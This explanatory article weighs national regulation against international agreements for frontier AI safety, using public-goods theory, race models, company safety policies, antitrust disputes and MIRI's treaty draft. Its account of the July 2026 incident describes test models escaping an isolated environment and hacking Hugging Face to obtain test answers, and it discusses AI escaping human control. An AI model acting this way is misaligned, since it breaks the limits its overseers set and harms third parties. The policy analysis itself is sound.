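# International agreement or national regulation as the route to safe frontier AI when few countries lead

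## What the two routes are and who leads

A government whose companies lead in artificial intelligence (AI) can make them careful in two ways. It can regulate them under its own law, negotiate a joint limit with the rival state behind it, or do both. Researchers, company leaders and officials disagree about whether either route would be enough alone for frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. They are concerned with large-scale dangers, such as AI systems that escape the control of the people running them or help someone build a biological weapon.

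Competition makes the choice hard. A developer that spends time and money on precautions may fall behind one that does not, and each may cut its safety effort because it expects the other to, which people in the field call a race to the bottom. A national law can hold every company under it to the same standard, but it does not directly constrain a competitor in another country. An international agreement could cover that competitor if its government consents and then complies.

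### The terms

National regulation means binding rules that one state, or the European Union, imposes on developers within its reach without any other state's consent. An example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the bill would require developers to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from that internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

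An international agreement is enforceable if the states in it can detect breaches and punish them severely enough to deter them. Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping its commitment. Scott Barrett, who studies why countries cooperate, sets out two requirements for deterrence in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The punishment has to be severe enough that a country does better by cooperating than by cheating and being punished. It also has to be credible, meaning that the countries imposing it are better off doing so than letting the breach go. It is hard to meet both requirements because harsher punishments tend to hurt the countries imposing them more.

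Barrett finds the tension easiest to resolve between two countries. Suppose the United States and Canada each promise to stop polluting the Great Lakes for as long as the other does. If one cheats, the other has good reason to start polluting again, so the threat is credible without an outside enforcer. The result holds only under certain conditions and weakens as more countries join, which is one reason it matters that few countries lead in AI. It is less clear whether the result carries over to AI, because a state that believes the race could end in catastrophe may not want to punish a cheat by resuming it.

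The leader is the country ahead in frontier AI, and the follower is the country close enough behind to catch up. The lead is the gap in capability between them, usually measured in months. If the follower's best model today can do what the leader's best model could do eight months ago, the lead is eight months.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. A pause goes further and stops the development of more capable models until stated conditions are met. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where training continues under pacing. Fist and colleagues describe pacing as a set of thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky, combined with incentives for companies that cross one. The incentives would encourage those companies to move resources from the riskiest research into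 making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. Either pacing or a pause could be adopted through national regulation or international agreement.

### What "sufficient" means

A route is sufficient if it alone would keep the risk of catastrophe from any developer, anywhere, acceptably low. American law could make every American model safe to use and still be insufficient if a company elsewhere trained a model that its staff could not control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that researchers prefer agreements to domestic rules partly because AI-related harms cross borders.

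A treaty can also fall short if it limits the models that companies sell but not the ones they run internally, or if it leaves out a third country that later catches up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that rules need not be identical everywhere, but someone has to address the gaps between them.

People also disagree about what it would take to make the risk "acceptably low." In a remark reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, describes experts as split between a 2–20% chance and a 90%-or-higher chance that AI destroys civilization. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might accept a national law that halves it, while someone who puts it above 90% would not, even if both agreed exactly on what the law would achieve. A route that doesn't make the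 risk acceptably low may still be well worth taking.

The two routes are also compatible. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note that nuclear safety developed mainly through national regulation, and that the Three Mile Island accident drove changes in the United States that later contributed to international standards. They think AI could follow a similar path, but warn that great powers acting separately may set off further racing.

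### Weakest links and best shots

Whether one country's law could be enough depends partly on how different countries' efforts combine, which economists describe using the theory of public goods. A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others.

The standard theory assumed that contributions simply add together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other possibilities. Let x₁, x₂, … , xₙ stand for what each of n members contributes and X for the amount that everyone ends up with. Then:

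- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, … , xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, … , xₙ)

The locked front door of a block of flats is a weakest-link good, because one resident who props it open exposes the whole building even if the other nine lock it every night. A call to the fire brigade is a best-shot good, because one resident's call protects the whole building and further calls add nothing.

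Suppose three countries put efforts of 9, 8 and 2 into safety. Under the weakest-link rule, the world's level of safety is 2, the lowest of the three. Raising the most careful country's effort from 9 to 10 changes nothing, while raising the least careful country's effort from 2 to 3 helps everyone. Under the best-shot rule, the level is 9, the highest, and the least careful country's low effort does not matter. A national law raises only the effort of the country that passes it.

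Both patterns occur between states. Smallpox eradication needed every country, and Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* describes how the campaign's success in 1977 depended on health workers isolating one patient in Somalia. Deflecting an asteroid would need only one country with the right technology.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall less far short under the weakest-link rule than in the summation case, and further short under the best-shot rule. Nobody can rely on the others when the smallest contribution determines the outcome, because anyone who contributes less than they do lowers it immediately. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, so everyone can wait for somebody else to act.

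Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods explains when a single country will provide a global public good alone. If the country that gains most would benefit by more than the full cost, it has reason to pay for all of it, as the United States had with polio vaccine. If the cost is more than any one country's benefit but less than all countries' combined benefit, they have to pool their money. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, adds that even a country that would gain from acting alone may hold back in the hope that another will pay.

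For weakest-link goods, Barrett asks instead whether the last country would want to do its part once every other country has done so. If it would, the countries need to coordinate and perhaps help the poorest among them, but they don't need to punish anyone. Otherwise, they need enforcement. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether a rival with good reason to believe the leader is being careful would want to be careful too.

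Blomquist and colleagues find that parts of AI safety fall under each rule. Unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone, which is the weakest-link pattern. A breakthrough in making models robust, or in proving mathematically that they behave as intended, looks like a best shot, because others could adopt it once somebody found it.

Barrett uses polio as an example of both patterns. Knowing how to make the vaccine was a best-shot good, which researchers in one country supplied. Eradicating the disease is a weakest-link good, because the vaccine has to reach people everywhere. A safety technique resembles the vaccine more than the asteroid mission, because it protects the world from a careless developer only if that developer adopts it. Blomquist and colleagues observe that much safety research also improves capability, so a leading government may hesitate to share a technique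 for fear of giving its rival an advantage.

Two features of AI make the weakest-link problem less severe. First, most countries have no developer near the frontier, so there are few links. Second, if a danger appears only above some level of capability, the leader's law covers every developer that could cause it for as long as only the leader's companies have reached that level. The argument for national regulation therefore depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. Once the follower reaches the same level, the minimum standard of safety also depends on the follower.

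### Who leads

The United States leads. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also compete. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London but American-owned. China follows, through companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that US companies and policymakers fear such models are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond any one government's control.

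The European Union has a broad AI law, the AI Act, but few frontier developers of its own, the best known being Mistral in Paris. Its rules affect frontier AI mostly through foreign companies that want to sell to Europeans. Most other countries use AI built elsewhere. They would share the consequences of a catastrophe, but the decisions that could prevent one rest, as Blomquist and colleagues put it, with a few key decision-makers.

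### How the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026, most of this was discussed mainly by academics and campaigners. Axios traces the change to a series of disclosures by the leading companies. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to explicitly call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development.

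On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. METR, an independent research organisation, later investigated and found that about 700 agents (AI systems acting on their own over many steps) had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

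The incident happened during an internal test, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that applied only to products on the market would not have covered it. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so an American law covering internal testing could have applied to this case without a treaty, but it would not have applied to the same failure at a Chinese company.

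A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to government because each company, and each country, is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

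SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. By August 4 there were more than 1,300, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to an early tally that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

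The signatories favored different routes. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted to start at home, with stronger transparency about training and internal use, but added that transparency alone would not solve an international race. Soares, who did not sign as an employee of any of these companies, thought the letter was too soft.

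In early September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI went further. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated initiatives to pace development were likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing a catastrophe. It is striking that people who had just written binding rules thought such rules, at least at state level, were unlikely to be enough. But they addressed the statement to the companies, and coordination among American companies would fall short of an agreement with China.

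Later that month, company leaders themselves called for a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Amodei proposed starting by placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating among democracies, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments as far as verification allowed.

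## Why competition pushes developers to cut safety

The argument that competition makes AI less safe does not assume that developers are reckless. Precautions slow a developer down, while getting ahead brings customers, staff and investors, and the sums are large. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. If a model does serious damage, most of it falls on people outside the company. Each developer therefore takes fewer precautions than they would all choose if they decided together.

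Suppose two developers, A and B, can each skip a round of safety testing. A developer that skips alone takes $2 billion of business from the other. Each skipped round also causes $10 billion of expected harm, of which $1 billion falls on A, $1 billion on B and $8 billion on the public. The developers' gains and losses, in billions of dollars, are then:

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B +1 |
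| **A skips** | A +1, B −3 | A −2, B −2 |

A and B are each better off skipping testing, whatever the other does. If both therefore skip, each ends up $2 billion worse off than if both had tested, and the public bears $16 billion of expected harm. A mutual promise to test would not prevent this, because each would gain $1 billion by breaking it. A fine of more than $1 billion would, provided one government can fine both. If only A's government imposes the fine, A tests and B skips, which leaves A $3 billion worse off and B $1 billion better off than if both had tested. The expected harm to the public is still half what it would be if both skipped.

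Company leaders and their critics both accept that competition can push developers to cut safety. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and Karpf, who opposes letting the industry regulate itself, agreed completely. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that some industry insiders think the race may be incompatible with safety. It is less clear how strong the pressure is and what would relieve it.

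### A model in which the lead determines safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how careful a developer would be in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has n teams and four quantities:

- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- s is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
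- c − s is the team's score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.

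Suppose the teams know each other's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e.

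With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. If the lead stayed at 0.2, reducing enmity to 0.2 would make the leader completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

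The race model does not include a law that binds only the leader, but its rules can be applied to one. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader's government requires total safety. If the lead is 0.2, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and it does so because winning is worth more to it than the 0.5 it would get by staying behind. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. If the lead is 0.4, the leader would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 without the law. With the law, the follower wins with a safety level of about 0.6, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to about 40%. In this model, a strict law in one country can make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on the lead, and that country loses the race in both cases.

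The number of teams and what they know also matter. For the highest enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and having more rivals makes a weak team less likely to win.

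Knowing about capability makes the race more dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity and µ are both low, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. The danger from knowing about capability does not necessarily count against inspections between rival countries, because an inspection could also show how careful a rival is being, which the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordinated teams could agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow.

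The model assumes a single finish line, one winner, and teams that know exactly how much risk they are taking. The relationship it describes between lead, enmity and safety is more useful than its percentages, which are not forecasts.

### Where regulation helps and where it does harm

Real developers release one model after another, and an accident can set them back. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race with many rounds. A safe developer spends resources on safety in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips that spending and moves at a higher speed, v, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize. Developers tend to copy strategies that have earned more.

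When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If everyone rushes, the prize comes v times faster but each developer keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. The developers as a group do better by being safe when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/v.

Safety needs a higher risk than this before it spreads by imitation. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it against another unsafe one. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, rushing wins three times as much before speed and setbacks come in. Safety therefore spreads only when

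p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety on their own, so regulation changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being safe but rush anyway, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that rushing gives developers a better result on average, so forcing them to be safe could do harm.

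The last finding depends on measuring welfare only by what the developers gain and lose. The thresholds stay the same when a setback also hurts other developers in the race, but the model leaves out harm to everyone else. Few people outside the race would accept a 30% chance of a catastrophe in exchange for faster innovation. If the model counted them, regulation would help against dangers on that scale even when their probability was well below 33%.

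The model also includes a simple form of enforcement, in which an unsafe developer has some chance each round of being caught and losing that round's gains. This has little effect in a short race. Even with a 50% chance of detection per round, unsafe developers dominate at a setback risk of 60%, because the final prize is much larger than the gains they lose. A regulator would need penalties on the scale of the prize. In a long race, good enough detection can keep unsafe behavior rare.

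Retaliation does not solve the problem in a short race either. Han and colleagues added developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, much as the two countries in Barrett's Great Lakes example would. This did not change the thresholds, because the rival already has a head start by the time such a developer responds.

### The evidence from companies

Companies' own safety policies give some idea of whether the incentives assumed in the models are real. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." The company said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards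 at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from careless competitors and wanted room to respond, but not that the company has lowered a safeguard for that reason. If OpenAI kept to the conditions, they would limit how far it could lower its safeguards.

Anthropic's case is stronger evidence because the company gave up an existing commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties safeguards to what its models can do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It replaced the policy on February 24, 2026, and dropped that pledge.

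In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic attributes the change in its policy to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

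In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but the promises depend on its competitors. If it has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. It says it may also pause in other circumstances. The first promise closely resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

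Competition alone does not explain the change. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers hold back while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen." When it announced the revision, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply even to a company with no rivals. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic also complained of an anti-regulatory political climate. However, Firstpost reports that in a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" along with the lack of effective regulation.

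The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming the policy change on competitive pressure was an oversimplification, but not wrong. He added that many outsiders saw a broken commitment, and that some of them now put no weight on any company's safety promises. Distrust also affects the race, because a developer that does not believe its rivals' promises has less reason to keep its own.

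Companies are also reportedly spending less time on testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes a Financial Times story from April 2025. Testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days with its later model o3, and people involved said the work was less thorough and had too few resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

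This evidence comes closer than the policies to showing that competition reduced safety work, but it relies on unnamed sources. Some of the lost time may also reflect smaller changes between models. In the same month, OpenAI said that it was now improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was using more automated tests to keep up. Smaller changes do not explain the complaints about resources.

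One case suggests that a leading developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning (a kind of training in which models learn by trial and error), slowed its wider development and paused work on its next model, Astra. But OpenAI did this after an embarrassing failure of its own, when it had already suffered many of the consequences of carelessness, and the race argument is about precautions taken before that happens.

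### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also raise standards, an idea he calls a race to the top. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and good practices attract talented staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

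There is some evidence that one developer's safety commitments can encourage others to make similar ones. Anthropic reports that within months of its first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company, and OpenAI followed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that later that month, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

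It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Anthropic's example. The July incident had alarmed the whole industry by September, and the president's involvement gave companies another reason to sign. The quality of the evaluations is also uncertain. thezvi writes that evaluators have had less access than originally promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators told NPR that without uniform rules they have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest.

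Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, since a company can raise its rivals' safety standards more effectively when it leads, but staying ahead also speeds up the field. Thezvi thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as safety, and the level of safety it is racing toward is still far too low. Karpf objects to the proposals coming from Anthropic, because he sees it as the company winning the race and does not think it should decide how the race is run.

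Anthropic's policy suggests that the race to the top has limits. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay a model in the meantime. Competition can plausibly spread precautions that are cheap, visible and attractive to recruits. Slowing down has none of these advantages for a company whose rivals keep going. Amodei now wants legislation to require it.

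### Why the companies cannot simply agree

American competition law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down, even if they would all prefer a slower race. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as an agreement to limit output or innovation. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company did not intend to wait for one.

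On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are seeking an injunction and triple damages, and that their case rests almost entirely on public statements. They treat the essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk.

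*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. As evidence that coordination began earlier, they cite the passage on competitive pressure in the July employee letter. The employees had given that pressure as their reason for wanting coordination. The plaintiffs' reading of the law would therefore let companies slow down only on their own, which competition discourages them from doing.

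Officials have been wary of granting an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. He thought the combination would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to a few large companies writing the rules while exempt from antitrust law.

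Others think antitrust law already gives companies enough freedom to work together on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that had reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats.

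Much of the disagreement arises because people use "safety cooperation" to mean two different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that sharing a vulnerability or a defensive technique resembles the cybersecurity work that regulators have already accepted. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is much closer to what competition law exists to prevent. OpenAI could therefore say it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, while an agreement on pacing remained legally doubtful.

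The proposed remedies differ in how clearly they would allow a joint slowdown. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share information about certain dangers, including loss of control and biological threats. The bill would not obviously cover a joint slowdown. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow one, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. New guidance from regulators would help less than an exemption, because it would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

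The plaintiffs in the California case point out that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down. A slowdown required by federal law would therefore be harder to challenge in court than one the companies arranged themselves. It would also remove each American company's fear of falling behind the others, but not its fear of falling behind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

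## The case that only an enforceable international agreement is enough

American law could stop American companies from racing each other, but Chinese companies could keep going. Some people think this makes national regulation alone inadequate. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They believe that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that it would endanger everyone no matter which country built it.

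The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has developed this position in the most detail. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that "nothing less than this" would prevent smarter-than-human AI from destroying humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They published an online companion, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, while admitting that they were not policymakers and did not know international law well.

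MIRI's governance researchers produced a fuller version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. Earlier that year, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compared several courses the world might take and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except building the means to switch off dangerous AI development and then halting it. The rejected courses include light regulation like today's and a standoff in which countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage.

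A much larger group signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized in October 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The one-sentence statement, which appears in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. It does not mention a treaty, so signing it does not imply support for MIRI's design.

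### A ban or a slower pace

Supporters of pacing, such as Amodei, expect companies to keep building more capable models. Supporters of a ban think companies should not be trying to build superintelligence at all. After the company leaders' call for a slowdown in September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote that pacing "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat." Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a worldwide prohibition would reduce that threat.

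Other supporters of a ban are less dismissive of slowing down. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls for pacing from world leaders at the United Nations, but added that the situation required practical solutions. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough.

Supporters of a ban also disagree about how much to prohibit. ControlAI has given congressional offices a draft bill that would ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue. MIRI would stop general-purpose models from becoming more capable, because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce a model that is too capable. ControlAI's narrower ban would face the same difficulty, since a regulator would have to recognize a forbidden project before its developers finished it.

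Few in this camp object to national laws as a first step. In September 2026, the British member of parliament Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced American legislation with similar aims. Miotti supports an American ban but says it must come with an international policy to prevent and deter the development of superintelligence elsewhere.

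### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI that nobody can control endangers everyone, wherever its developers are. This is a technical claim.
2. One country's law leaves developers in other countries free to build such a system. This is a political and legal claim.
3. A lead only postpones the moment when those developers can build it. This is partly technical and partly political.
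4. Nobody is likely to learn how to control such a system in the time a lead provides. This is mostly technical.

If all four are true, a limit has to bind every state whose developers could cross it.

Scher and colleagues base their technical claims on how companies make AI. A model's behavior comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that an automated training process sets, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from those numbers or write new goals into them. Developers have also failed at easier problems, such as preventing users from tricking models into ignoring their rules. Miotti argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could pursue its own objectives.

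Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction reason enough to halt, so the case does not require certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, rejects the premise that superintelligence threatens human survival. It argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for instance by helping develop a vaccine against every dangerous virus. The vaccine example is a good reason to consider the benefits a halt would sacrifice, but it does not show that developers could control a superintelligence.

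The premise about national law is more widely shared. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter, also concludes that countries cannot effectively regulate AI alone, partly because no country has a monopoly on developing it. But the premise is too strong, because a leading country can influence foreign developers through its markets and its control of chips.

Scher and colleagues quantify the claim that a lead only postpones the problem. In late 2025, they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody stopped others, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. They add that it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

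Those delays are inadequate only if learning to control superintelligence takes longer. MIRI thinks it might take decades. Someone who expected a solution within a year, perhaps with AI doing much of the research, could accept the other premises and still think a long enough lead would suffice. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated safety research an irresponsible gamble, because any AI able to solve the problem may not be safe to use.

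Binding every state may not require every state to agree. A powerful country could try to stop the others by cutting off their chips or attacking their data centers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposal warns that states that recognize the danger may do so, and presents the agreement as a way to avoid a war. MIRI does not rely on consent alone, however, since under its draft the United States and China would agree with each other and then persuade or pressure everyone else.

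### How MIRI's agreement would work

The draft has fifteen articles. In Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, and a technical body that does most of the work. The council acts by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

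Articles II and IV limit the amount of computation a developer can use to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
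| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Prohibited |

These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

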